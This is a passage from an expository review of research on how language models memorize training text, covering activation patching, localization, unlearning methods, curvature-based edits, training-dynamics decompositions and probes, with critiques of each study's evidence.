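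Huang and colleagues ran the test on 50 sequences they had added to the training data of a 160-million-parameter model. A smaller share of tokens depended on the prompt later in a sequence. Many of the other tokens depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. In text without a clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words in the prompt. The pattern was similar for 50 sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorized in pretraining.

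These results help explain why a memorized passage has low loss. The mean loss averages over some tokens that are easy to predict because the model has stored something about the passage, and others, like "much", that are easy for any good model of English.

However, a token can be independent of the prompt and still come from memory. Once a model has reproduced the first line of a poem, that line may be enough to identify the poem, in which case replacing parts of the original prompt would have no effect. The test also replaces only one activation at a time, so if two words in the prompt each identify the passage, replacing either one alone has no effect.

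The opposite error is also possible. In the list "181 182 183", replacing the activations at the last number would probably change the model's next number, so that prediction would score high for dependence on the prompt even though the model has not memorized the list. An intervention on the prompt can reveal copying or counting, but it can't establish that a prediction came from a particular training text.

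The model can recite the book even when the prompt differs from the original text. Pythia 6.9B still continued with "perfectly normal" when Huang and colleagues changed the street to Oak Street, or changed the surname to Slytherin and the house number to twenty-one. When they changed only the surname, to Kingsley, the model continued with "the proud parents of a bouncing baby boy". Changing "proud" to "glad" also stopped the recitation. Replacing words with related ones was more likely to preserve it than replacing them with random ones, so the model seems to respond to the general content of the prompt rather than to one fixed phrase.

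### Moving activations between two models

To distinguish memorization from general ability, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control and treatment models. They had added the sequences only to the treatment training data.

The researchers examined 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that the treatment model had memorized, and set aside the roughly 25 percent that the control model also predicted. For the remaining tokens, they gave both models the same prompt and copied activations from the treatment model into the control model.

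Copying the residual stream after the last layer into the control model made it predict the next memorized token in 85 percent of cases. This is mainly a check on the method. The control model only has to turn the copied activation into token probabilities, so the result shows that the two models represent information in compatible ways. Replacing activations at a single layer could make the control model output one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row.

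The more informative experiment tests one layer at a time. It asks whether the control model's own MLP can do the same work as the treatment model's MLP if it gets the same input. Here are invented success rates for one layer:

| What the researchers copy from the treatment model | Control model predicts the memorized token |
|---|---|
| Only the activations that bypass the MLP | 20% |
| Those activations and the MLP's input | 50% |
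| Those activations and the MLP's output | 70% |

If the treatment model's MLP adds 50 percentage points, from 20 to 70, and the control model's MLP adds 30 when it gets the same input, the control's increase is 30 ÷ 50 = 60 percent of the treatment's. In the real experiment, this share was above 50 percent for most MLP and attention layers. It fell to around 30 percent in a few low layers, which probably store more of the new information.

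Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization relies heavily on general language modelling. The evidence supports this for single tokens in a small model, but "over half the work" doesn't mean that over half of the memory comes from general ability. The treatment model's input to a layer may already contain the memorized information, so the control model's layer may only pass it on. The two models also started from the same checkpoint, so most of their weights were still similar.

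Another experiment tested which weights have to change for a model to memorize a sequence. When the researchers froze the attention heads and trained only the MLPs, the model could still memorize about 40 tokens of a sequence that recurred every 10,000 examples, about 80 percent of what a fully trainable model memorized. When the sequence recurred every 50,000 examples, training only the MLPs or only the attention heads was not enough to memorize it. The researchers conclude that memorization needs changes in the MLPs but can largely reuse existing attention patterns. The MLPs also contain about twice as many weights as the attention heads, so the comparison partly reflects their greater capacity.

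### Wrong answers that a model can only memorize

It is hard to tell which of a model's predictions on ordinary text come from memory. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, avoided this problem by training small models on questions with deliberately wrong answers. In one task, 5 percent of the four-digit additions in the training data had a random sum that was wrong in every digit. A model can learn to predict such a sum only by memorizing it.

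The models first learned to add. At step 4,000, they gave the correct sum even for the questions whose training answers were wrong. They began to memorize the wrong answers after step 5,000, and eventually gave nearly all of them while still answering new questions correctly.

A second task tested whether the memorized answers depended on general reasoning. The models learned the relationships among a set of invented people, then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model has to work out who Adam's mentor is to answer correctly, but it could memorize a wrong answer by linking it directly to the whole question.

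Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the model's activations and, as a comparison, removed information in a random direction. Removing the mentor information made the correct answers less likely, as expected, but it also substantially reduced the probability of the memorized wrong answers. Memorization evidently relied partly on the steps the models used for reasoning. This result agrees with the cross-model experiment and doesn't depend on an extraction test to identify what a model has memorized. But the models had only four or eight layers, and a random answer to a short question is quite different from a page of prose.

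### Searching for the parts involved

If a model relied on a few dedicated parts for recitation, an evaluator might check whether those parts were active when it predicted a suspicious passage. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for such parts in the smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters). From 13,450 paragraphs of the Pile, they selected 442 that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens and 12,422 that it continued correctly for at most ten.

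The first experiments changed single tokens in the prompts. In one paragraph, changing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier. On average, though, changing one token disrupted memorized paragraphs less than non-memorized ones.

They then calculated gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. For memorized paragraphs, a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers than for other paragraphs. One attention head, head 2 in layer 1, stood out in several analyses. It attended most to rare words, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and word frequency. The researchers suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

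The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget memorized paragraphs by changing only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights and did less damage to other paragraphs. Changing a random 0.1 percent did not work. The selected weights therefore matter for these paragraphs, but memorization was spread across many layers. Activation patching also identified different components than the gradients did.

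Choosing paragraphs that the model completes exactly also brings the errors of extraction tests into the analysis. In one of the 442 paragraphs, the prompt contains "get three actions in your inbox every week" and later ends with a second "get". The model can copy the next seven words from the prompt, but not the rest of the sign-up notice, so the components involved in completing this paragraph may include ordinary copying heads. Another newsletter notice in the set passed the greedy test with a mean loss of 1.07 nats per token.

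#### Circuits of 14 and 141 connections

Lasy and colleagues studied the same model and looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that account for a particular behaviour. They started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model completed exactly, then shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the original text. This gave them two comparisons:

- To study how recitation begins, they paired a prompt that was one token away from the memorized text with a similar prompt that was not from a memorized passage.
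- To study how recitation continues, they took one prompt and added either the next memorized token or the token the model preferred.

In the first comparison, replacing the activations on 141 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections with those from the other half of each pair had almost the same effect as replacing all the activations. In the second, replacing them on 14 connections was enough. Replacing them on random sets of connections had almost no effect.

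The larger circuit also worked on the second comparison, where it cut the share of memorized tokens that the model ranked first from 97 to 12 percent, but the smaller one did poorly on the first comparison. Both could stop recitation on other kinds of text. On GitHub code, for example, the 14-connection circuit cut the share from 77.6 to 10.2 percent. Neither was good at starting recitation. On web text, the same circuit raised the share from 5.2 percent to either 23.8 or 8.2 percent, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct.

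Lasy and colleagues were suspicious of such a small circuit, and the result has a simple alternative explanation. The two prompts in each pair for the second comparison differ only in their last token. In one example, the memorized next token is "hockey", and the prompt ends in either "Pakistani field" or "Pakistani politician". A circuit that only passes the last word to the later layers would meet the test's criterion, with or without memorization. Running the same experiment on unmemorized passages would show how much of the result this explains.

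The model may also be reciting some of the text by filling in a common template, since many of the printed examples are short athlete biographies in the same format. When the researchers set the activations to zero or to an average value instead of using matched prompts, the circuits no longer explained the model's behaviour. They expected this because such replacements can push a model into states it never normally reaches, but the result leaves the circuits without independent support.

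*Guess or Recall?* uses a less direct method, training classifiers on a model's attention weights and then examining the classifiers to see which regions matter. Its localization therefore depends on what the classifiers used, and it leaves out the MLPs, which the frozen-attention experiment suggests are essential.

### Looking for weights whose location is known

A localization method may report some weights for any text, whether or not they are the right ones. To check this, someone needs to know the right answer in advance. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created one by deciding where a model would store a text. They used 156 sentences about people and things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they:

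1. chose a small random set of weights in the model's MLPs;
2. trained only those weights until the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05;
3. gave the modified model to a localization method without revealing which weights had changed;
4. counted how many of the chosen weights the method found.

Here the cause of the low loss is certain, because training changed nothing else. A real model has no such restriction, so it may spread a memorized text over far more weights. A second benchmark therefore used text that the models had memorized in ordinary pretraining. Nobody knows where that text is stored, so the researchers switched off the neurons that each method selected. They then checked whether the model forgot the target text while keeping other memorized texts. (A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP.)

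The five methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. The best, Hard Concrete, comes from research on shrinking networks by removing unnecessary parts. Removing the 0.5 percent of neurons it selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7 percent of the target tokens on average. However, removing one text without damaging others was difficult with all the methods. Chang and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons matter for the target but are not specific to it.

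Suppose switching off a group of neurons raises the loss on a passage from 0.02 to 3. The model needs those neurons to predict the passage well, but it may also need them for every licence notice or every line of code. Or the neurons may only pass on information that the model stores elsewhere. To show that they store this passage, the evaluator would have to compare this increase with the change in loss on similar text that the model originally predicted equally well.

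An unlearning method can appear to remove only the intended data without precisely targeting the weights that store it. *LACUNA* (2026) is a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods target the right weights. In its tests, one method cut the exact-match score to 1.6 percent for the email addresses it was supposed to remove and kept it at 100 percent for those it was supposed to retain, but the method's localization AUC was 0.500, the same as chance.

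### When removal blocks only one prompt

A model may stop reciting a passage after an intervention because it has forgotten the passage, or only because the usual prompt no longer works. Huang et al. tested this on the methods from Stoehr et al. and Chang et al. They applied each method to passages that the smallest GPT-Neo model had memorized, then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. These prompts started or ended at a different point in the text, or replaced a word with a similar one.

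The table shows the average number of tokens, out of 50, that the model reproduced correctly. The averages for altered prompts include only the most successful prompt for each passage.

| Method | Original prompt | Different position | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training on all weights to raise the loss) | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients | 23 | 36 | 34 |
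| Removing selected neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages that the model reproduced in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. One model trained to forget a long hexadecimal code got it wrong with the original prompt, but reproduced it perfectly when the researchers removed a few characters from the beginning of the prompt.

Removing neurons was more robust to the altered prompts, but often left the model producing repetitive text. Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points on the passages the researchers wanted to remove, but also by about 9 points on others.

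Measuring only the loss after the original prompt would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten. But the altered prompts exaggerate the difference somewhat. Trying 1,000 prompts and keeping the best result gives a model many more chances than trying one. Some prompts also include up to 20 tokens of the passage the model was supposed to forget, which makes the rest easier to guess. Trying the same prompts on a model never trained on the passage would show how much these two advantages matter. They could explain some of the gains on a standard legal notice, but not how a model completes a long, random-looking code.

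### Removing directions by curvature

Most removal methods need a list of passages to forget. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove memorized text in bulk, without such a list. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorized example tends to curve sharply, because small changes to the weights can keep the model from reciting it accurately.

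Averaging over many texts reverses the pattern. Each memorized passage depends on its own directions, which hardly affect other texts, so the average loss is nearly flat along them. The model constantly uses the directions that support grammar and other general skills, so the average loss curves more strongly along them. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the flattest directions.

To estimate curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded two things for each weight matrix. One was the pattern of activations going in, and the other was the pattern of gradients coming out. Each pattern splits into independent directions with a strength. Pairing an output direction with an input direction gives one component of the weight matrix, and

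curvature of the component ≈ strength of the output direction × strength of the input direction

Suppose a matrix has output directions with strengths 9 and 1, and input directions with strengths 8 and 2. Multiplying each output strength by each input strength gives the curvatures of its four components, 72, 18, 8 and 2, which add up to 100. To keep at least 60 percent of the total, the method retains only the first component and sets the other three to zero. The researchers used this 60 percent threshold on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B.

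They compared the edit with two alternatives. Balanced Subnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. The other uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find and remove the components that contribute least to the weight matrix itself, which requires no data.

| | Original model | Balanced Subnet | Curvature edit | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized web passages reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
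| Memorized historical quotations reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The quotations are the harder test because none of the methods trained on them. The curvature edit removed far more of them than Balanced Subnet did, but on the 7-billion-parameter model the simpler SVD method did almost as well as the curvature edit. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter model, which still reproduced 27.7 percent of the quotations after that edit and 39.6 percent after SVD. The researchers also used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, so the method still depends on some examples.

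The altered-prompt test supports the edit, though not completely. With prompts that started or ended at a different point, the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, a smaller increase than Huang and colleagues found for gradient ascent. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories and expect that further training could bring some back.

#### Damage to arithmetic and facts

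The curvature edit raised perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8, which is an increase in loss of 0.18 nats per token. The damage was very uneven:

| Task | Share of original performance left after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

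In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model, then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy fell by 78 percent on questions about company chief executives but hardly changed on questions about a country's largest city.

This makes the edit a poor test for memorization. If an evaluator removes the flat directions and the loss on a passage rises sharply, the model may have memorized the passage, or the passage may contain arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had memorized arithmetic problems or uses specialized components to calculate. They found that recitation, factual recall and arithmetic are all sensitive to the same kind of change.

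### Tracing the loss back through training

The methods above examine finished models. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, instead calculated how each step of training changes the loss on a given sequence, and which texts and weights cause the change. Each update to the weights is a sum of contributions, one from every text in the batch, plus contributions from momentum and from weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The effect of one contribution is

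change in loss = −(sensitivity × size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the sequence changes when the weights change, and size is how far this contribution moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that would lower the loss fastest. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the movement lowers the loss if alignment is positive and raises it if alignment is negative. The same calculation can be done for each layer separately.

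Suppose a sequence has a sensitivity of 2. Training on it moves the weights by 0.05 with an alignment of 0.3, which lowers its loss by 0.030. The other texts in the batch move the weights by 0.4 with an alignment of −0.02, which raises its loss by 0.016. Overall, the loss falls by 0.014. If the next batch doesn't contain the sequence but its other texts have the same effect, the loss rises by another 0.016, which more than reverses the decrease.

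Eichin and colleagues found this kind of conflict for sequences with more than five copies in the training data. Other training text and weight decay kept pushing up the loss on these sequences, especially through the lower layers, so the model needed repeated copies to retain them. Memorized sequences with five or fewer copies faced little of this conflict, which may be why a few exposures were enough to memorize them.

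Both kinds also benefited more from their own updates. In Pythia 1B, the average alignment between a sequence and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for the rare ones and about 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorized. The decomposition is exact in theory, but the researchers approximated it by simulating updates at saved checkpoints and leaving out momentum, because the Pythia developers had not released the necessary records.

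#### Predicting what a model will memorize

The researchers then tested whether these quantities could predict which sequences the finished model would reproduce. They used 128 sequences, half of them memorized, and trained a simple classifier on measurements from one checkpoint at a time. At step 10,000 of Pythia 1B's 143,000 training steps, the accuracy was:

| Measurements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
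| Loss alone | 84.4% |
| Decomposition alone | 75.0% |
| Both | 90.6% |

On its own, the decomposition was less accurate than loss, but combining the two raised accuracy from 84.4 to 90.6 percent, a gain of eight sequences out of 128. For Pythia 6.9B, the combination raised accuracy from 77.3 to 88.3 percent, or by about 14 sequences. Loss probably does worse on larger models because they also predict unmemorized text well.

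These figures make loss look like a better detector than it would be in practice. Eichin and colleagues had excluded code and repetitive sequences, which cause many false alarms, and half of their sample was memorized. If the model had memorized only 1 percent of a collection, and the classifiers were equally accurate on memorized and unmemorized sequences, about 5 percent of the sequences flagged by loss alone would be memorized, compared with about 9 percent of those flagged by the combined classifier.

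The labels are also uncertain. The sequences came from a public list of sequences that Pythia models complete exactly, but the researchers could not reproduce the exact completions for around 10 to 20 percent of the ones they sampled. They attribute this to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

#### Switching off the weights it identifies

Finally, Eichin and colleagues zeroed the weights that had contributed most to lowering the loss on the memorized sequences. When they chose the weights using measurements from step 2,000, removing 0.02 percent of Pythia 1B's weights prevented nearly all exact completions by the finished model. With measurements from later in training, removing a tenth as many was enough. These smaller removals changed the loss on unmemorized sequences by less than 0.1.

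In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head in a low layer also stopped most recitation, which supports what Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. The same calculation had suggested that the model learned memorized text mainly in its MLPs, yet most of the weights that stopped recitation when changed were in attention layers. This may be because the MLPs store the text and the attention head helps retrieve it, in which case disabling the head would leave much of the stored information in place.

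The researchers measured the success of the removals with each sequence's original 32-token prompt. The removals may therefore have stopped those prompts from producing the text without erasing it from the model, as gradient ascent did in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

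## Reading memorization from activations

Reciting and copying can produce the same loss but may produce different activations in a model. Slonski objects to loss-based detection because of this ambiguity, and looked for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. A probe learns from labelled examples and can use any difference between the two groups, including ones the researcher did not intend.

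### One hundred texts and one neuron

Slonski built a detector for Pythia 1B in six steps:

1. Collect 100 texts that the model has probably memorized, such as famous speeches, Bible passages, licences, nursery rhymes and common disclaimers. Keep only texts whose tokens the model predicts with very high confidence.
2. Match each one with a similar text that the model has not memorized, such as another speech of the same style and length.
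3. Label 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorized, with at most 100 from any text.
4. Rank the model's neurons by how well they separate the two groups, and choose one as an automatic labeller.
5. Run about 400 million tokens of general text through the model. Save runs of at least ten tokens in which the neuron's activation stays in the memorized range, and runs in which it stays outside. This gave a million tokens of each kind.
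6. Train probes on these two million tokens.

The ranking in step 4 used Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on memorized tokens − mean on other tokens) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Slonski counts a d of 1 or more as effective separation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 1 gives at most 69 percent accuracy, and 99 percent requires a d of about 4.7. But the best neuron in the layer 10 MLP reached 99 percent on the hand-labelled tokens. After further tests, Slonski chose neuron 1857 in that layer as the labeller.

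The finished probes classified tokens with 99.9 percent accuracy. The same procedure produced a separate probe for repetition, which also had nearly perfect accuracy. It could detect inexact repeats, such as a web address made from the title of the article above it.

Slonski then used the memorization probe to suppress recitation. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the intervention subtracts part of the activation along that direction:

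new activation = old activation − α × (projection)² × direction

The projection is how far the activation extends along the direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention. Squaring the projection concentrates the change on strongly memorized tokens. With α at 0.2, a projection of 3 shrinks to 1.2, while a projection of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.45. After the intervention, the loss on memorized texts rose to about the level of the matched texts, whose loss hardly changed. In Martin Luther King's line about his children living "in a nation", the model's top guess became "house", with a probability of 22 percent.

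This is better evidence than a correlation, but a search algorithm chose the intervention's strength at each layer to produce this very result. Running the same search with random directions would show how much the probe's direction matters. Testing the intervention on counting lists would also help, because the model predicts them just as confidently without having memorized them.

### What the 99.9 percent measures

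The labels for the two million tokens came from neuron 1857, so the 99.9 percent is how often the probes agree with that neuron. Step 5 also made the test easier by leaving out short runs and tokens near the threshold. Slonski points out that the memorized tokens came mostly from sources such as books and licences, while the others could come from anywhere, so the probes might have learned to recognize the source.

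To check this, Slonski tested the probes on a curated set of memorized and unmemorized texts of the same kinds. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent, which rules out the possibility that the probes merely distinguish speeches from web pages. But although the method is meant to replace loss, its first labels for which texts count as memorized still come from the model's confidence, which is very close to loss.

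Slonski's probe classified some sequences as memorized even though their mean loss was above 2, so it wasn't just reproducing loss. Slonski read 1,000 of these sequences. In 79.2 percent, most of the text was easy for the model to predict and a few tokens were very hard, typically because a website had reused a template with a new name in it. Slonski counts these as memorized, but under the counterfactual definition, the template would score near zero if only one such page were left out of the training data.

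Another 10.6 percent were calls to action, such as "Click here to", and 7.4 percent were disclaimers. Slonski considers both to be errors, although common disclaimers were among the memorized texts in step 1. To reduce these errors, Slonski trained a new probe whose target for memorized tokens depended on their loss:

target = (1 − min(loss, 2) ÷ 2)²

A token with a loss of 0.03 gets a target of 0.97, and one with a loss of 1 gets 0.25. The average score on the misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27. These targets make the probe more cautious, but they also train it to predict loss, so it is less useful as independent evidence when the loss is low. A stock phrase with a loss of 0.03 would still get a target of 0.97 if the neuron had labelled it as memorized.

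### Memorization, fame or confidence

The simplest alternative explanation is that the probe detects the model's confidence. Activation 1668 in Pythia 1B's residual stream has a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top guess. It separates memorized from unmemorized tokens well, but it also separates repeated tokens from ordinary ones. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that adjust a model's confidence in general, some by moving its predictions towards the overall frequency of each token.

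Slonski knew about this problem and chose the labelling neuron partly using confident predictions that came from repetition, factual knowledge and patterns, all labelled as not memorized. One experiment suggests that this worked. When the prompt contained five exact copies of a memorized speech before the speech itself, the repetition score rose to 100 out of 100 and the memorization score in the last layer fell from 98.6 to 40.8. The score from a pure confidence detector should have stayed high. Slonski interprets the result to mean that the model copies from the prompt when it can.

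Fame is harder to rule out. Slonski put various texts before speeches that the model had not memorized and measured the memorization score on their first 20 tokens:

| Text placed before the speech | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a random text" | 15.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five speeches the model has not memorized | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
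| Five speeches the model has memorized | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

The model's predictions hardly changed in any of these cases, so the score can rise without the model recalling any more text. In the middle layers, the probe seems to respond partly to signs that a famous text is coming. The last layer is much less sensitive to the word "Bible", but five memorized speeches still raise its score to 25.1. The score typically drops to zero after the first 20 tokens, so the effect matters most for short passages.

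### Testing a probe on texts it has not seen

Rupa and Andy (2026) ran a stricter test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They paired memorized texts, mostly software licences and web boilerplate, with altered versions. For example, they changed the opening of the MIT licence from "Permission is hereby granted" to "Permission is explicitly denied". They trained a probe to distinguish memorized from altered texts on all the pairs except one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair. To estimate how well a probe could do without memorization, they also trained probes to distinguish two altered versions of the same texts. These reached about 70 percent accuracy in the middle of GPT-2 Medium and 80 percent in Mistral-7B, so a raw accuracy of 80 percent would be weak evidence of memorization.

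Subtracting this baseline left an average gap of 0.19 to 0.35 across three models. For Pythia-70M, with seven pairs, the gap was 0.323. But an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, had a gap of 0.188. The two networks differed more clearly by layer. The random network's gap was largest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained network's peaked at 0.643 in layer 4.

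The baseline also doesn't control for the oddness of altered text, because it compares two altered texts, while the main test compares an original with an altered one. For example, a licence that denies permission under all conditions is odd in ways unrelated to memorization. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of the two groups, accuracy fell to between 59 and 73 percent.

In another test, they ranked 4,000 documents from the Pile by the share of tokens Pythia-70M guessed correctly, then compared the top 30 with some of the lowest-ranked. They used this measure instead of loss because boilerplate can have low loss whether or not the model has stored it. But boilerplate also ranks high on this measure, and 28 of the top 30 documents were from GitHub. The low-ranked documents were in the training data too, so this test mainly shows that a probe can distinguish predictable text from unpredictable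 text.

Rupa and Andy also removed the probe's direction from the activations in layer 4 of Pythia-70M. The gap in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the loss on the memorized texts rose by at most 0.116 nats per token, and the model still recited them. A probe can therefore find information that the model barely needs to predict the text. Slonski's intervention had a much larger effect, but it acted on many layers with strengths chosen for that purpose.

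### What a control model would settle

In ordinary training data, famous texts also have thousands of copies, so fame and memorization nearly always occur together. To separate them, a researcher can train one model on data that includes a set of speeches and a control model on the same data with every copy of those speeches removed, then fit a probe in each model to distinguish the speeches from matched ones. If the probe is 95 percent accurate in the first model and 90 percent accurate in the control, almost all of its success comes from the texts themselves. If accuracy in the control is 50 percent, the probe depends on something the first model learned from those speeches.

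The researcher should fit a new probe in each model because two models can represent the same information in different directions. A reused probe could fail on the control model for that reason alone. Even with a perfect result, the probe might be detecting confidence rather than memorization, because training on a speech also makes a model more confident about it. To rule that out, the researcher would need to compare tokens with equal loss in both groups.

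In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used most of these controls to study when a model learned something, not whether it could recite it. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about them in six stages. Probes distinguished names in the first stage from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including names the probes had not been trained on. Accuracy was 50 percent on a model without the fine-tuning, so the probes could not have relied on the names alone.

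The researchers also balanced the two groups for activation size and several measures of confidence. At most token positions, this reduced the probes' accuracy little more than discarding the same amount of data at random. Activations can therefore contain information about training history that simple measures of confidence don't explain. But when each person appeared in two stages with different questions, probes could identify the stage of a particular question only about 60 percent of the time. The trace was much stronger for a name than for an exact training example, and a test for verbatim memorization needs to detect the exact example.

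For pretraining, researchers could use the model pairs from *Hubble* (2025), where only one model in each pair trained on the inserted texts. Applying Slonski's method to such a pair would test it much better than applying it to another set of famous speeches.

### Guessed and recalled text

Attention weights might also show how a model reproduces a text, because they measure how strongly each position draws on every earlier one. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier used attention weights to test the division of memorized sequences into recitation, reconstruction and recollection. They reasoned that if these categories reflect different mechanisms, a classifier should tell them apart using only the attention weights.

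Each sequence had 64 tokens, half of them prompt, so each attention head produced a 64 × 64 grid of weights. The researchers combined the heads in each layer and trained convolutional neural networks, a type of classifier common in image recognition, on the grids from three Pythia models. They tried 54 ways of grouping the sequences and reported the lowest F1 score of any group in each. F1 combines the share of a group's sequences that the classifier finds with the share of the sequences it assigns to that group that belong there.

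| Groups | Lowest F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not memorized, recitation, reconstruction, recollection | 64.7% | 79.6% |
| Not memorized, guessed, recalled | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Not memorized, reconstruction, all other memorized text | 87.7% | 90.7% |

Three groups are easier to separate than four, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. When scores are rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect classification, the lowest scores in the first two rows are 53 and 84. The classifiers were least accurate on recollection, the category for rare sequences without a simple pattern. They classified 67 percent of these sequences correctly and labelled 18 percent as reconstruction.

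A sequence counts as guessed if the model completes it exactly and it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It follows a counting or repeating template.
- Its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words the prompt and the continuation share in the same order, is at least 0.5.
- Its ROUGE-3 score, which measures how many three-word sequences they share, is at least 0.5.

For example, the prompt "the red door is open" and the continuation "the blue door is open" share four of five words in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 0.8. They share only one of three three-word sequences, so ROUGE-3 is 0.33. The continuation counts as guessed because meeting either condition is enough. A list of software packages whose lines differ in only one word also counts as guessed under this rule, though the older categories treated it as recollection.

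All other memorized sequences count as recalled, which is a misleading name for some of them. For example, the stock phrase "please do not hesitate to contact us" would count as recalled because it shares few words with a typical prompt. *Guess or Recall?* describes recalled text as highly duplicated, but the rule doesn't depend on the number of copies. The third row of the table also weakens the case for the wider definition of guessing, because the older, narrower definition does about as well.

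The high F1 score results partly from how the researchers defined the group. A guessed continuation repeats words from its prompt, and attention heads that copy tend to attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated word. This produces diagonal lines in the grid, which convolutional networks are good at finding. The classifier may therefore be detecting the same word overlap that defines the group.

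The agreement with attention patterns is also only correlational so far. A head can attend strongly to an earlier word without changing the model's prediction. An interchange intervention could test for a causal effect by replacing the output of the heads that produce the diagonal lines. If the categories reflect different mechanisms, the replacement should disrupt guessed text far more than recalled text. Dentan and colleagues suggest such experiments as future work.

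They also conclude that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion, because recollection has no distinctive attention pattern. That goes further than the evidence. A model could recall a text it saw three times in the same way as one it saw a thousand times, and its attention weights would then not depend on the number of copies. Their analysis of the study by Stoehr and colleagues is more useful. They found that 54 percent of the memorized paragraphs in that study were code, so the low-layer attention head that stood out there may be involved mainly in continuing patterns.

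### Information present and information used

Probes for membership have the same weakness as loss tests when members and non-members come from different years. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen2-7B activations for a WikiMIA-style dataset split by date and reached an AUC of 0.78. When they compared examples from the published post-training data of Tulu 3, an open model, with held-out examples from the same sources, the best AUCs were 0.553 and 0.605.

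The models and stages of training also differ, so the dates may not explain the whole gap. The 0.78 was well above a text-only baseline that used word frequencies and surface statistics, but activations represent the meaning of a text much better than word counts do, so a probe could detect recent topics that the baseline misses. A fairer baseline would be the same kind of probe applied to a model trained on neither group.

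Dai and colleagues then asked whether membership changes what information is present in the activations or how much of it reaches the output. They measured both through the prediction of the next token. Suppose the losses at one layer, in nats, are:

| Basis for predicting the next token | Loss |
|---|---|
| Overall token frequencies | 6.0 |
| A probe trained on the layer's activations | 3.5 |
| The model's own output step, applied directly to the layer | 4.2 |

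decodable information = 6.0 − 3.5 = 2.5

used information = 6.0 − 4.2 = 1.8

The remaining 0.7 nats are present in the layer, but the model's output step can't yet decode them. Calling information in an intermediate layer "used" overstates its role, because later layers may still transform or discard it. At the last layer, the output step gives the model's actual prediction, so used information equals a constant minus the loss, apart from a restriction on the vocabulary.

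To isolate the effect of training, the researchers analysed both quantities with the difference-in-differences method that Lesci and colleagues used for loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems increased both kinds of information more for members than for non-members. A membership attack that uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for reconstructing candidate texts, reduced used information overall, but less for members. By the last layer, the difference in used information was 0.18 to 0.20 nats in favour of members, with no comparable difference in decodable information.

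Swapping activations between the original and trained models supported this finding and suggested that the effect arises after layer 8, but each run used only 32 or 64 problems. In a separate check on one set of problems, a probe trained to identify members directly did no better after fine-tuning than before.

### Training that loss does not detect

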